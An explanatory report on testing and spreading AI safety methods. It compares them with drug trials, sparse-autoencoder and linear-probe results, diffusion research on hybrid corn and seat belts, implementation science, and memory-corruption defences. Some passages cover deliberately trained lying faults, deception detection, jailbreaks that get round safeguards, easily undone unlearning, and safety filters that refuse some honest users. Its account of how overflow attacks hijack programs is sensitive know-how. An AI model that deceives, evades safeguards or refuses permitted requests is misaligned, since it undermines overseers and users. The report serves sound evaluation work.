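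In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) defend their finding that about 77 per cent of reported failures in human trials had biological causes, such as a lack of benefit or harmful side effects. Groenen had objected that a drug can also fail to show a benefit because its developers chose the wrong patients or dose. Filipova and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these causes. The team, which includes campaigners against animal experiments and employees of companies working on alternatives, also cites figures for animal toxicity tests. The tests had a specificity of 84 per cent, but they missed about half of the harms that appeared in people (48 per cent sensitivity), and more than half of their warnings were false (43 per cent predictive value).

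### Where AI safety research could go wrong in the same way

Nobody knows the base rate or specificity for AI safety findings, so the formula cannot give a predictive value for the field. It does help identify research habits that would produce false positives.

Many academic experiments use small models because large ones cost too much to train or are closed to outsiders. A small model resembles a laboratory mouse in being cheap and easy to control but different from the system that matters. A method for spotting deception, for example, might work only because the model is too weak to deceive well. (Some methods also stop working when newer models arrive.)

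Results from artificial tests may also fail to hold up in practice. A researcher may train a fault into a model on purpose, such as a habit of lying about one topic, and then see whether a method can find it. Knowing the right answer makes the method easy to score. But a fault added in an afternoon may be much easier to find than one that developed during months of ordinary training.

Some safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, also measure general ability. A more knowledgeable model will probably give fewer false answers on a truthfulness test even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. Researchers who apply a new method and switch to a better model at the same time may credit the method for an improvement that came from the better model. They can avoid this by comparing equally capable models with and without the method.

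Defences that only their inventors have attacked deserve particular suspicion. Inventors tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence, and they have little reason to keep going once it holds. Real attackers study the defence and adapt to it. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, for example, proved easy to undo. Determined opponents therefore need to test a defence before anyone relies on it.

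A false positive may also do more damage in AI than in medicine. Kane and Kimmelman can tolerate some false positives because a drug has to pass human trials before doctors prescribe it widely, whereas an AI developer can put a method straight into a product after its own tests. An extra safeguard that doesn't work wastes some money and computing power. The damage could be much worse if the company uses the method in place of another safeguard, or relies on it to conclude that a dangerous model is safe to release.

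### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

A well-documented example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Few of these numbers mean anything to a person on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will represent something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

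The autoencoder turns the activations *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and uses a dictionary *D* to approximate *h* as *b* + *Dz*, where *b* is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and this approximation, plus a penalty for using many features. Neither term directly rewards the autoencoder for finding the concepts that the model itself uses, or for being useful to anyone.

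In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the tool on a practical task: detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards). They had hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, and would therefore work better on new jailbreaks.

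The team compared the sparse autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probes did better than the autoencoders and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. The tool at first looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but they found that simple methods could achieve comparable results. Their study and DeepMind's are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In a summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team adds that the error in rebuilding activations may be a poor guide to practical usefulness,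 so researchers could steadily reduce that error without producing a more useful tool.

By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They found that the choice of comparison affected the results. Some favourable results came from comparing autoencoders with a simple classifier that used only the activations at the last word or word fragment of a text. When other researchers let the classifier use the whole text, the autoencoders' advantage shrank. The studies also used different models and data, so the choice of comparison may not fully explain why their results differ.

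The survey also reports that, in several settings, common measures of how understandable features are gave similar scores to a trained model and one with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score on these measures cannot show that researchers have found what a trained model learned. The survey also describes an experiment with artificial data, where the right features were known. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it could use 20 at a time but only 23.4 per cent when it could use 50, and nobody knows the right setting in advance for a real model.

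A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest things that nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a use for autoencoders in that kind of exploration. But a company that wanted to detect a known kind of harmful request in early 2025 would have done better with a probe.

The DeepMind team published its findings informally because it did not think they suited a paper. Many negative results are never published even informally, so other teams may spend months rediscovering them.

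### Checks to make before promoting a method

Comparing a new method with a strong, simple baseline is usually the check that takes the least work, so it makes sense to do it first. The baseline should be the best simple alternative that a practitioner could use today, such as a linear probe or a plain written instruction to the model. It should get the same data and as much tuning as the new method. Researchers should also try the method where it ought to fail, for instance on a model with random weights, because if it still appears to work there, the test is flawed.

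Independent replication comes next. If the inventors release their code, data and model weights, others can rerun the experiment far more easily than a cancer laboratory can repeat work in mice. But a rerun only catches errors in the original analysis. A real replication uses new data, and preferably another model, and the people doing it should say beforehand what result would count as success. Outsiders testing a defence should know how it works and have time to design attacks against it. Reporting the original and repeat results separately is also safer than averaging them. In simulations of animal and human studies, Huang and colleagues found that pooling the results often indicated success when only one of the two studies had strong evidence.

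The last check is a test on a current model, in conditions close to real use. It should measure what the method costs, whether it makes the model worse at other things, and how often it raises false alarms on ordinary requests. University researchers can do much of this on the best models with public weights, but only the developer can test a method that needs access to a closed model's internals.

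A method that fails a check may still deserve more work. If debate had done poorly with the weak models of 2018, for instance, that would have been little evidence against it. Researchers who publish a failure should record which model they used and what it could do, so others can tell when the method is worth trying again.

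## Judging how readily a method will spread

Some sound findings spread within months and others take decades. Much of the research on why began with studies of American farmers in the 1940s. Everett Rogers, an American communication researcher, later built the results into a theory of the diffusion of innovations, meaning how new ideas, practices or objects spread through a group of people. The theory is most useful as a list of questions to ask before spending money on promoting a new safety method, and is a poor guide to how many years the method will take to spread.

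### How hybrid corn reached Iowa's farms

Hybrid corn became available to Iowa farmers in 1928. It yielded about 20 per cent more per acre than older varieties, survived drought better and suited mechanical pickers. But its vigour lasted only one generation, so farmers who had always saved seed from their best plants now had to buy it every year.

In 1941 two sociologists, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, asked 259 farmers when and how they had adopted hybrid seed corn. Their paper, *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (Ryan and Gross, 1943), became the model for later studies. Rogers (1983) recounts in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* that all but two of the farmers had adopted the seed. Only 10 per cent had done so by 1933, but 40 per cent had by 1936, and adoption slowed again once few farmers were left. Plotted over time, the running total of adopters forms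 an S-shaped curve.

Little of the delay came from farmers not having heard of the seed. Almost all of them had heard of hybrid corn before more than a handful were planting it. On average they took about nine years to adopt the seed after hearing of it. The typical farmer planted it for three or four years, usually starting with a small plot, before using it for the whole crop. Most first heard of it from a salesman, but neighbours persuaded them more often than salesmen did. In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross add that some farmers were ten years or more ahead of others.

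These dates depend on farmers' memories of events up to 13 years earlier. Ryan and Gross also didn't ask which neighbours had advised whom, so they had to infer how the idea spread from farm to farm.

### Five attributes that affect the speed

Rogers (2003), in the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, names five attributes that help explain why some innovations spread faster than others:

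- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces. Money matters here, but so do convenience and prestige.
- Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs. A health worker in a Peruvian village spent two years urging 200 families to boil their drinking water, and persuaded 11. By local custom, only sick people drank boiled water.
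- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it increases.
- Trialability is how easily people can try it on a small scale. Every farmer in the Iowa study who adopted hybrid corn first planted it on part of his land.
- Observability is how easily other people can see the results. In California, solar water heaters often appeared on three or four houses in the same block, while many other blocks had none.

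All five attributes describe the innovation as seen by potential adopters, whose views may differ from the experts'. In the studies Rogers reviewed in 1983, most of which concerned American commercial farmers, the five together accounted for 49 to 87 per cent of the variation in speed of adoption. Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein reviewed 75 studies in 1981 and found the most support for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and less for the other two.

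The economist Zvi Griliches thought that profit mattered most in the long run. In his study, local profitability explained about 30 per cent of the differences in how fast American districts and states adopted hybrid corn. Rogers replied that farmers "are not 100 percent economic men", and pointed to hybrid sorghum in Kansas, where compatibility had mattered more than profit. A 1980 reanalysis of Griliches's data found that profitability and compatibility both matter and neither replaces the other.

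### Who adopts first, and whom others copy

Rogers also sorts people by when they adopt. If adoption dates follow a bell curve, the first 2.5 per cent are "innovators", the next 13.5 per cent "early adopters", the next 34 per cent the "early majority", the following 34 per cent the "late majority" and the last 16 per cent "laggards". The boundaries are standard deviations from the average date, and Rogers acknowledges that there are no sharp breaks between the groups. In Iowa the innovators had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, so they could better afford a failed experiment. Waiting may be rational for laggards if one bad harvest would ruin them.

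People often do not copy innovators, and may think them odd. Opinion leaders, the people whose advice others seek, are more common among the early adopters, who are a little ahead of the group but still respected within it. The Peruvian health worker concentrated on the wrong women. One convert was an outsider from the highlands, and another woman who boiled her water was known in the village as "the sickly one". Rogers reports that promotion has the most effect while opinion leaders are adopting, usually when 3 to 16 per cent of the group has adopted. On this view, a respected engineering team at an AI company would be a more valuable first user than an enthusiast whom other engineers ignore.

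### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass turned this account into an equation:

*new adopters in a period = (p + qN/M)(M − N)*

Here *M* is the number of people who will ever adopt, *N* is the number who have already adopted, and *M* − *N* is the number who have yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the rate at which people adopt without being influenced by earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. That influence also grows with *N*/*M*, the share who have already adopted.

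*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of these models and found typical values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. With these values, 30 people in a market of 1,000 would adopt in the first period, usually a year. Adoption would peak at about 111 people per period, when some 460 had adopted, then fall as fewer people were left to adopt. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the time of the peak as ln(*q*/*p*) ÷ (*p* + *q*), which is 6.2 periods for these values. If *p* were 0.01, the peak would come after 9.3 periods.

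Hybrid corn took about five years to reach 10 per cent of the Iowa farmers, whereas the model with typical values predicts just over two. Growth from 10 to 40 per cent took three years, close to the model's prediction of 3.4.

The basic model assumes that *M* is fixed, that each person adopts once and never stops, and that all earlier adopters influence everyone equally. It also assumes that enough people are deciding separately for no single decision to change the curve much. Langrené and colleagues describe a version in which people adopt one at a time and at random, and its results match Bass's curve only as the number of people becomes very large. In that version, with five potential adopters and the typical values, there would be a 47 per cent chance that nobody had adopted after five years, whereas Bass's curve would show that a third had. Rivals who watch each other closely, or answer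 to the same regulator, may also all adopt at once. The curve is therefore little use for a method that only a handful of frontier developers can adopt.

### Methods whose benefit is that nothing happens

A preventive innovation is something people adopt now to avoid a possible harm later, such as a vaccination, an insurance policy or a seat belt. Rogers argues that such innovations spread unusually slowly because the reward is hard to see and comes at an unknown time, if at all. A driver who wears a seat belt and has no accident sees no benefit from it. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, again attributes the slow spread partly to delayed rewards.

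Seat belts also show that people may not use a protection even when it is installed. American law required belts in all new cars from 1968, but by the early 1980s use had levelled off at about 20 to 25 per cent. The government had tried to make people wear belts with 1974 models, which would not start until everyone in the front had buckled up. Drivers objected so strongly that Congress reversed the rule.

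Gawande (2013), in *Slow Ideas*, compares how quickly surgeons adopted two nineteenth-century inventions, anaesthesia and antisepsis. On 16 October 1846, a dentist in Boston used ether so that a patient would not feel a tumour being removed from his jaw. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and nearly every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia within seven years. Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method in 1867. It used carbolic acid to kill germs on hands, instruments and wounds, and it sharply reduced deaths from infection, which killed up to half of patients after major operations. Lister's recommendations took a generation to become routine. Some twenty years after he published them, surgeons at the hospital where the dentist had used ether still washed their hands only perfunctorily and operated in coats stiff with old blood.

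Gawande gives two main reasons why anaesthesia spread faster than antiseptics. Pain was obvious and stopped at once, while germs were invisible and infection set in well after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's own work easier, because patients no longer screamed and struggled, whereas carbolic acid, the antiseptic, burned the surgeon's hands. He rejects most other explanations because both inventions could attract paying patients, contradicted what surgeons believed, and were fiddly to use. Surgeons could also try either one on a patient.

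We cannot tell from two cases how much each difference mattered, and a visible benefit is not always enough to make a method spread quickly. In 1601 an English captain gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. Halfway through the voyage, scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three. The British navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. Rogers suggests that other remedies had their own supporters, and that James Lind, the naval doctor who confirmed the benefit in 1747, was not prominent enough for people to take notice.

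### Scoring two safety methods

Most AI safety methods are preventive, so they start at a disadvantage, but some have better prospects than others. The table scores two methods, a filter that checks the requests and answers of a finished model and the removal of dangerous material from the pre-training data. The scores are an illustration based on Rogers's definitions. A proper assessment would require asking the developers who might use the methods.

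| Attribute | Filter on a finished model | Filtering the pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Medium: blocks many harmful requests, but uses extra computing power and refuses some honest users | Medium: builds protection into the model, but is expensive and may remove useful knowledge |
| Compatibility | High: leaves the model as it is | Low: changes the process on which all the model's abilities depend |
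| Complexity | Medium: needs examples, tuning and updates | High: someone must decide what to remove from an enormous collection of text |
| Trialability | High: can run on a small share of requests, and engineers can switch it off | Low: small models give some idea, but a full test takes a full training run |
| Observability | Medium: engineers can count blocked requests, though not the harm prevented | Low: there is usually no unfiltered twin of the model for comparison |

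Based on these scores, the filter should spread sooner than changes to the pre-training data, and to more organisations, including downstream developers who can't change that data. A method's relative advantage depends on who adopts it. A company that publishes its model's weights gains little from a filter that users can remove, so it has more reason to change the data.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters of this kind, went from paper to product in under four months, as the scores would suggest. But learning from human feedback also became standard, even though it changes training. It comes after pre-training, so it is much cheaper to try than a change to pre-training itself. It also made models better at following instructions, which customers could see immediately. Like anaesthesia, it benefited the people who had to adopt it. A safety method that also improves the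 product may therefore spread well even if it is hard to apply.

### How far to trust the scores

Once we know what happened to classifiers or human feedback, we can easily find attributes that explain it. Rogers conceded that most research on the attributes had the same fault, which he called "postdiction instead of prediction". Researchers usually asked people to rate an innovation after it had spread. People who have used something for years may rate it highly because they are used to it, so the figures of 49 to 87 per cent probably overstate how well the attributes would predict an innovation's spread.

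Tornatzky and Klein recommended collecting the ratings before or while people decide whether to adopt something, as at least one earlier study of consumer products had done. *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale* (2025) covers the five attributes and a sixth, reinvention, which is how far users adapt an innovation to their own needs. Researchers could use such a scale to have engineers at several AI companies rate methods that nobody has deployed yet, then check a few years later which had spread.

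Forecasts from the Bass model are useful only if they come early, when there is little data from which to estimate *p*, *q* and *M*. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports errors large enough to make long-term predictions problematic. For six innovations, making the model more flexible only made the estimates less stable. *Diffusion of New Products* points out that the same pattern has recurred for many products in many countries. That is good evidence about the usual shape of the curve, but a forecaster also needs to know when the curve will rise and where it will stop. Sultan and colleagues suggest starting with the averages from past products and correcting them as new data arrive. This should help when the new product resembles the old ones, but AI safety has hardly any past cases to average.

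Successes are also easier to study than failures, because failed products leave few adopters to interview. Rogers cites an official estimate that 90 per cent of new products fail within four years. Organisations that promote innovations paid for much of the research, and the founding example, hybrid corn, was profitable for everyone in the study. Rogers calls the result a "pro-innovation bias", a habit of assuming that people ought to adopt and that those who refuse are being foolish.

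Bottle feeding shows the harm this can do. Companies selling powdered baby milk in poor countries based their advertising partly on diffusion research, and in many of these countries the share of babies who were bottle-fed rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Many families had no clean water and could not afford enough powder, so babies fell ill and died. Rogers's remedies include following innovations while they spread, studying those that fail and asking people why they refused them. For AI safety, that means treating a developer's refusal to adopt a method as possible evidence against it.

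The theory also grew out of research on individuals, mostly farmers, who could decide for themselves. Rogers argues that adoption slows as more people have a say, and cites evidence that American cities fluoridated their water faster when a mayor or city manager decided than when the public voted. In AI, a filter may need only one product team to agree, whereas a change to pre-training affects everyone who depends on the finished model.

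*Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations* (Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues, 2004) addressed this weakness in a review of 495 sources on how new practices spread in health services. It kept Rogers's attributes and added others, such as risk, the knowledge required and the support available to users. The innovation is only one of six parts of the review's model, as *Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* sets out. The others are the people meant to adopt the innovation, communication and influence, the organisation, its surroundings and the process of putting the innovation to use. *Nursing innovation* adds that, in this model, adoption often goes back and forth between stages instead of following a fixed sequence. Rogers's five attributes therefore give little indication of whether a particular hospital or AI company will adopt a method unless someone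 also examines how that organisation works.

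## Finding the obstacles inside an organisation and acting on them

Implementation science is the study of how to get proven practices into routine use. *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks* (Nilsen, 2015) distinguishes implementation from diffusion, the unplanned spread of a new practice, and from dissemination, the planned effort to tell people about it. Implementation is the work of fitting the practice into a particular hospital, school or company. Much of the early research was guesswork. In one review of studies on getting doctors to follow guidelines, only 10 per cent of the studies included an explicit reason for the method used.

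Researchers have since produced a large number of frameworks, which are structured lists of things that tend to matter. Nilsen sorts them by purpose:

- Process models guide action. They set out the steps from a research finding to its use, usually with a good deal of planning at the start.
- Determinant frameworks explain obstacles. They list factors that help or hinder a new practice, much as a checklist does, but they don't explain how each factor has its effect. The six-part model of Greenhalgh and colleagues is one of these.
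- Evaluation frameworks help people judge results. The best known is RE-AIM, short for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. A safety filter that blocked nearly every attack would score well on effectiveness, but badly on reach if the company had fitted it to only one minor product.

### Five places to look for obstacles

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), which dates from 2009, is one of the most widely used frameworks for explaining obstacles. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues revised it in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (2022), after surveying researchers who had used it. The new version has 48 factors, some with subdivisions, in five domains.

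| Domain | What it covers | Examples of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The new practice itself | Strength of the evidence, cost, complexity, whether people can try it on a small scale and undo it |
| Outer setting | The world around the organisation | Laws and professional guidelines, outside funding, pressure from competitors or campaigners |
| Inner setting | The organisation or unit that would use the practice | Staffing, culture, fit with existing work, priority compared with other projects, rewards and penalties |
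| Individuals | The people involved and their roles | Whether leaders and front-line staff have the need, skill, time, authority and motivation |
| Process | What people do to bring the practice into use | Assessing needs, planning, choosing strategies, running small tests, reviewing results |

The innovation domain overlaps heavily with Rogers's five attributes, and the other four domains cover what his list leaves out. In the Latin American study of steroids for premature birth, for example, the clinics' poor supplies of the drug belong to the inner setting, gaps in what doctors and midwives knew belong to the individuals domain, and the weak national guidelines belong to the outer setting.

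Users of CFIR have to separate the innovation from the strategy for introducing it. The innovation is what remains after the introduction ends. For example, a filter on an AI model is an innovation, and the training sessions that teach engineers to run it are a strategy. Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* that without a clear boundary, people can't tell whether a failure was due to the innovation or only to how it was introduced.

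The framework is not easy to use. In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents thought it at least partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16 per cent thought people outside research would find it easy. But many of the same users wanted additions, and the revision made the framework longer.

### From an obstacle to a remedy

Most projects that use these frameworks follow roughly the same procedure.

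1. Name the behaviour to change. "Take safety seriously" is too vague to measure. "Run the agreed set of attacks on every new version of the model before release" is specific enough that anyone can check whether it happened.
2. Interview the people involved. Reardon and colleagues recommend talking to those with power or influence over the outcome, which means the people who make the decision as well as the staff who would do the work. They advise against asking about every factor in CFIR. Interviewers should pick those that seem likely to matter and add open questions, such as why the organisation is adopting the practice at all.
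3. Rank the obstacles. Researchers rate how strongly each factor helps or hinders, then compare places where the practice took hold with places where it didn't. If staff complain about lack of time everywhere, lack of time does not explain the difference. Reardon and colleagues call the factors that do differ "difference-makers".
4. Match a strategy to each of the main obstacles. Training may help people who lack a skill, but people who lack time need fewer other duties or a quicker method.
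5. Measure both use and effect. Engineers might run a test before every release without making any model safer, and a company that counted only completed tests would miss this.

The fourth step has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have a standard list of 73 strategies to choose from. But *A scoping review of implementation science theories, models, and frameworks* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 theories, models and frameworks and found that those listing obstacles seldom paired them with strategies. It also found little testing of whether a given strategy removes a given obstacle, so for now people match the two mostly by judgement.

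### What audit and feedback achieves

Audit and feedback is among the most studied of these strategies. Someone measures how often a doctor follows recommended practice, compares the result with a standard and tells the doctor. *Audit and feedback*, a March 2025 review by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, covers 292 randomised studies found up to June 2020.

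In 177 of the studies, the researchers could compare feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient got the right prescription. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points. The weighted mean was 6.2 points (margin of error 4.1 to 8.2), or about six more patients in every hundred receiving the recommended care.

The mean and median differ partly because a few large gains raise a mean but hardly affect a median. If five programmes gained 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points, the median would be 3 and the mean 6.4. The real results are lopsided in the same way, since the middle half ran from 0 to 8.6 points. At least a quarter showed no gain. Ivers and colleagues also gave larger studies more weight in the mean, after allowing for how patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment and so add less information than patients of different doctors. The median is a better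 guide to the gain a single programme is likely to produce.

Feedback led to larger gains when doctors saw their own figures instead of their team's, and when it compared them with top performers or a benchmark. Comparing them with the average of all their colleagues did not significantly help. Feedback also worked better when it involved a respected colleague the doctor already knew, when it included discussion, and when it came with an action plan. Doctors who started from a low level improved more, as did those who also received other help, such as training or reminders.

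Most of these findings come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain them. Such findings can also be unstable. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that the previous Cochrane review linked repeated feedback to larger gains. Ivers and colleagues unexpectedly found the opposite. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback give firmer support for showing doctors how their peers perform and for making the most important problems easy to see and act on.

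### Getting doctors to stop

Some practices need to be abandoned, like the use of lidocaine after heart attacks. Researchers call this de-implementation. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 randomised trials of attempts to reduce low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that do patients little or no good. More than half of the trials concerned antibiotics. The table compares the main strategies with doing nothing.

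| Strategy | Trials | Change in low-value care | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating doctors | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Both of these | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| Educating doctors and patients | 10 | −30% (−43% to −13%) | Low |
| Educating both, with audit and feedback | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

These are relative changes, so they look larger than the percentage points in the Cochrane review. If 40 patients in 100 were getting antibiotics they did not need, a 23 per cent cut would lower that to about 31. Combining strategies seems to work better than using one alone, though different trials tested each combination.

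A fall in prescriptions is not always an improvement, because it can include treatments that patients needed. Of the 140 trials, 122 measured the total amount of care, but only 37 measured low-value care itself and only 14 reported on patients' health. Similarly, anyone who persuades an AI company to drop a safety test that is no longer informative should check that the company doesn't drop useful tests too.

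### Many frameworks and small gains

Critics of implementation science complain that it has produced too many frameworks and too few results. Wang and colleagues assessed 143 frameworks and rated only a third as high quality, though their standard was not especially demanding. A framework needed seven out of ten points on a checklist that gave one point for having a diagram. Four-fifths of the frameworks contained no explicit hypothesis. If a framework makes no claim that could be false, research cannot show that it is worse than its rivals, so bad frameworks stay in use.

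Having so many frameworks may do less harm than one would expect. Nilsen compared eight of the most cited and found that they use different terms for much the same kinds of influence. Researchers also concentrate on a few. *NIH Investment in HIV and Implementation Science* counts 36 frameworks across 226 American research awards, but CFIR and RE-AIM each appear in more than a third.

In 2014 *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* noted that three Cochrane reviews of audit and feedback in ten years had all concluded that it usually produces small but potentially important improvements. The median gain was 7 percentage points in the 2003 review, 4.3 in the 2012 review, which covered 140 trials, and 2.7 in the 2025 review. Later trials may have involved doctors who were already doing well, so the decline doesn't prove that feedback has become less effective. But hundreds of trials have not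 produced a version of feedback that is reliably more effective.

One possible reason is that researchers design strategies without thinking enough about the people who will have to carry them out. *Promises and pitfalls in implementation science from the perspective of US-based researchers* warns that many strategies are designed for the greatest theoretical effect and end up too complex or expensive for ordinary clinics. If so, the field has recreated the gap between research and practice that it was meant to close. Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues (2025), in *So what?*, partly blame academic incentives, since universities reward publications and grants more readily than changes in care.

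A small gain from feedback can be worth having if the feedback is cheap and reaches thousands of doctors, but it is less useful for a precaution that has to work every time. Doctors decide patient by patient, so persuasion is often the only tool. An AI company can sometimes do better by having its release software block any model that has not passed the required tests.

### An AI company deciding on a safety method

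Suppose an AI company is considering a new safety test for each model it releases. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) offers the best available evidence on what might get in the way. It reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who build AI systems in companies. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. The findings fit CFIR's five domains, although the review does not use that framework.

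**Innovation.** More than 100 of the papers described tools and guidelines too general for everyday work. For instance, fairness software designed for systems that sort cases into categories gave little help to people checking a chatbot for manipulative replies. The company would need to find out whether the test suits its own product, or adapt it. Nineteen papers proposed tools for a particular use or stage of development, and researchers designed many of these with the people who would use them.

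**Outer setting.** Staff often won support for this work by pointing to regulation, including laws that had not yet come into force. In two studies, work on explaining models' decisions also gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it.

**Inner setting.** More than 120 papers report that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Product teams set the deadlines and budgets, so testers had time only for superficial checks. Managers resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups found it hardest to spare people.

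**Individuals.** A similar number of papers report a lack of expertise, even among people whose job was responsible AI. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results to defend their model.

Checks often came at the end of development or after the product was in use. Many practitioners feared that their procedures were turning into box-ticking. A few companies judged employees' performance partly on how well they documented their work, which gave people a reason to keep doing it.

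Since 2023 these studies have also reported progress, including more specialist jobs, more routine testing and much wider awareness of the issues. But complaints about time and priority have continued, which suggests that publicity would now achieve little by itself. Training also would not help an engineer whose manager allows no time for the test. Deng and colleagues recommend giving named people responsibility for the results and building the work into existing reviews and launch decisions, both of which act on the inner setting.

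It is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier developers. Most of the studies concern older systems that make predictions, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lack of expertise is probably a smaller problem in companies that employ many safety researchers, but pressure to launch could easily be greater. The evidence also comes largely from interviews, often with people who work on responsible AI and have good reason to stress how little support they get. The number of papers that mention an obstacle reflects how often researchers heard about it, not how much it matters. Only two of the 161 papers report a controlled experiment, so there is much less evidence about how to remove the obstacles than about what they are.

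### Outside review as audit and feedback

Outsiders who test a company's safeguards against a standard and report what they find do much the same job as a hospital auditor. In 2026, for example, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring after an outside test.

The medical trials suggest ways to make such reviews more useful. Reviewers could send each team the results for its own system instead of an overall verdict on the company. They could compare those results with the best safeguards in the industry instead of the average. They could also put the most dangerous weaknesses first, discuss them with the engineers, and agree who will fix each one and by when. No trial in an AI company has shown that these steps work.

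Hospital audits count the same routine act across many patients, so a doctor cannot do well by correcting a few known cases. This advantage will be hard to reproduce in AI safety, because a company that receives a list of holes in its safeguards can close only those and leave similar ones open. Any later test therefore needs to include attacks that the company has not seen.

Trust also conflicts with independence. Doctors responded better when a colleague they knew was involved in the feedback. But Deng and colleagues point out that evaluators are not truly independent if the company commissions their work, because it chooses what they assess and on what terms. Splitting the job might solve this. People outside the company's control would decide what to test and run the tests, and a respected engineer inside the company would take the results to colleagues and work out the repairs with them.

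## Why industry left some security defences unused and adopted others

For more than forty years, attackers have broken into computers through memory corruption, a kind of programming error that lets them overwrite parts of a running program. Researchers have proposed many defences. Some reached most computers within a few years, while industry ignored stronger ones for a decade or more. Since all these defences address the same problem, comparing them gives a fairly good idea of why companies adopted some and not others.

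### How the attacks work

A running program keeps its data in numbered memory locations and finds it with pointers, which are stored addresses. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, programmers have to make sure themselves that each pointer leads to the right place. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 100-character name and someone enters 200 characters. Without a check, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That might include a return address, which is where the processor continues when the current part of the program finishes. An attacker who replaces the return address controls what the computer does next.

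*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) breaks such attacks into steps. ("SoK" means "systematisation of knowledge", a type of computer security review.) The attacker makes a pointer invalid, uses it to overwrite an address with the location of useful code, and gets the program to jump there. The attacker may have put that code into memory or may reuse fragments of the program in a new order. Other attacks change ordinary data, such as the entry that records whether a user is an administrator, or make the program reveal secrets, without redirecting it. A defence can act at any of these steps, but one that acts only on the final jump can't stop attacks that don't redirect the program.

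### Cheap defences spread first

A stack canary is a secret random number that sits between a program's data and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, and the program stops when it detects the change. Researchers published the idea in 1998, and by 2002 Microsoft had built a version into its compiler, the software that turns source code into processor instructions.

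Address randomisation moves the parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know which address to use. PaX, a Linux security project, described it in 2001, and Microsoft included it in Windows Vista in 2007. Processor makers also added a setting that stops the computer from running data as if it were code.

Szekeres and colleagues compared these defences with others that industry had not taken up. The table shows how much each one slowed programs down.

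| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to run data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, in its usual partial form | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation for the whole program, on older 32-bit processors | 10% | 26% | No |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of every return address) | 5% | 12% | No |
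| Control-flow integrity (checks on where a program may jump) | 16% | 45% | No |
| Checks on every use of a pointer | 116% | 300% | No |

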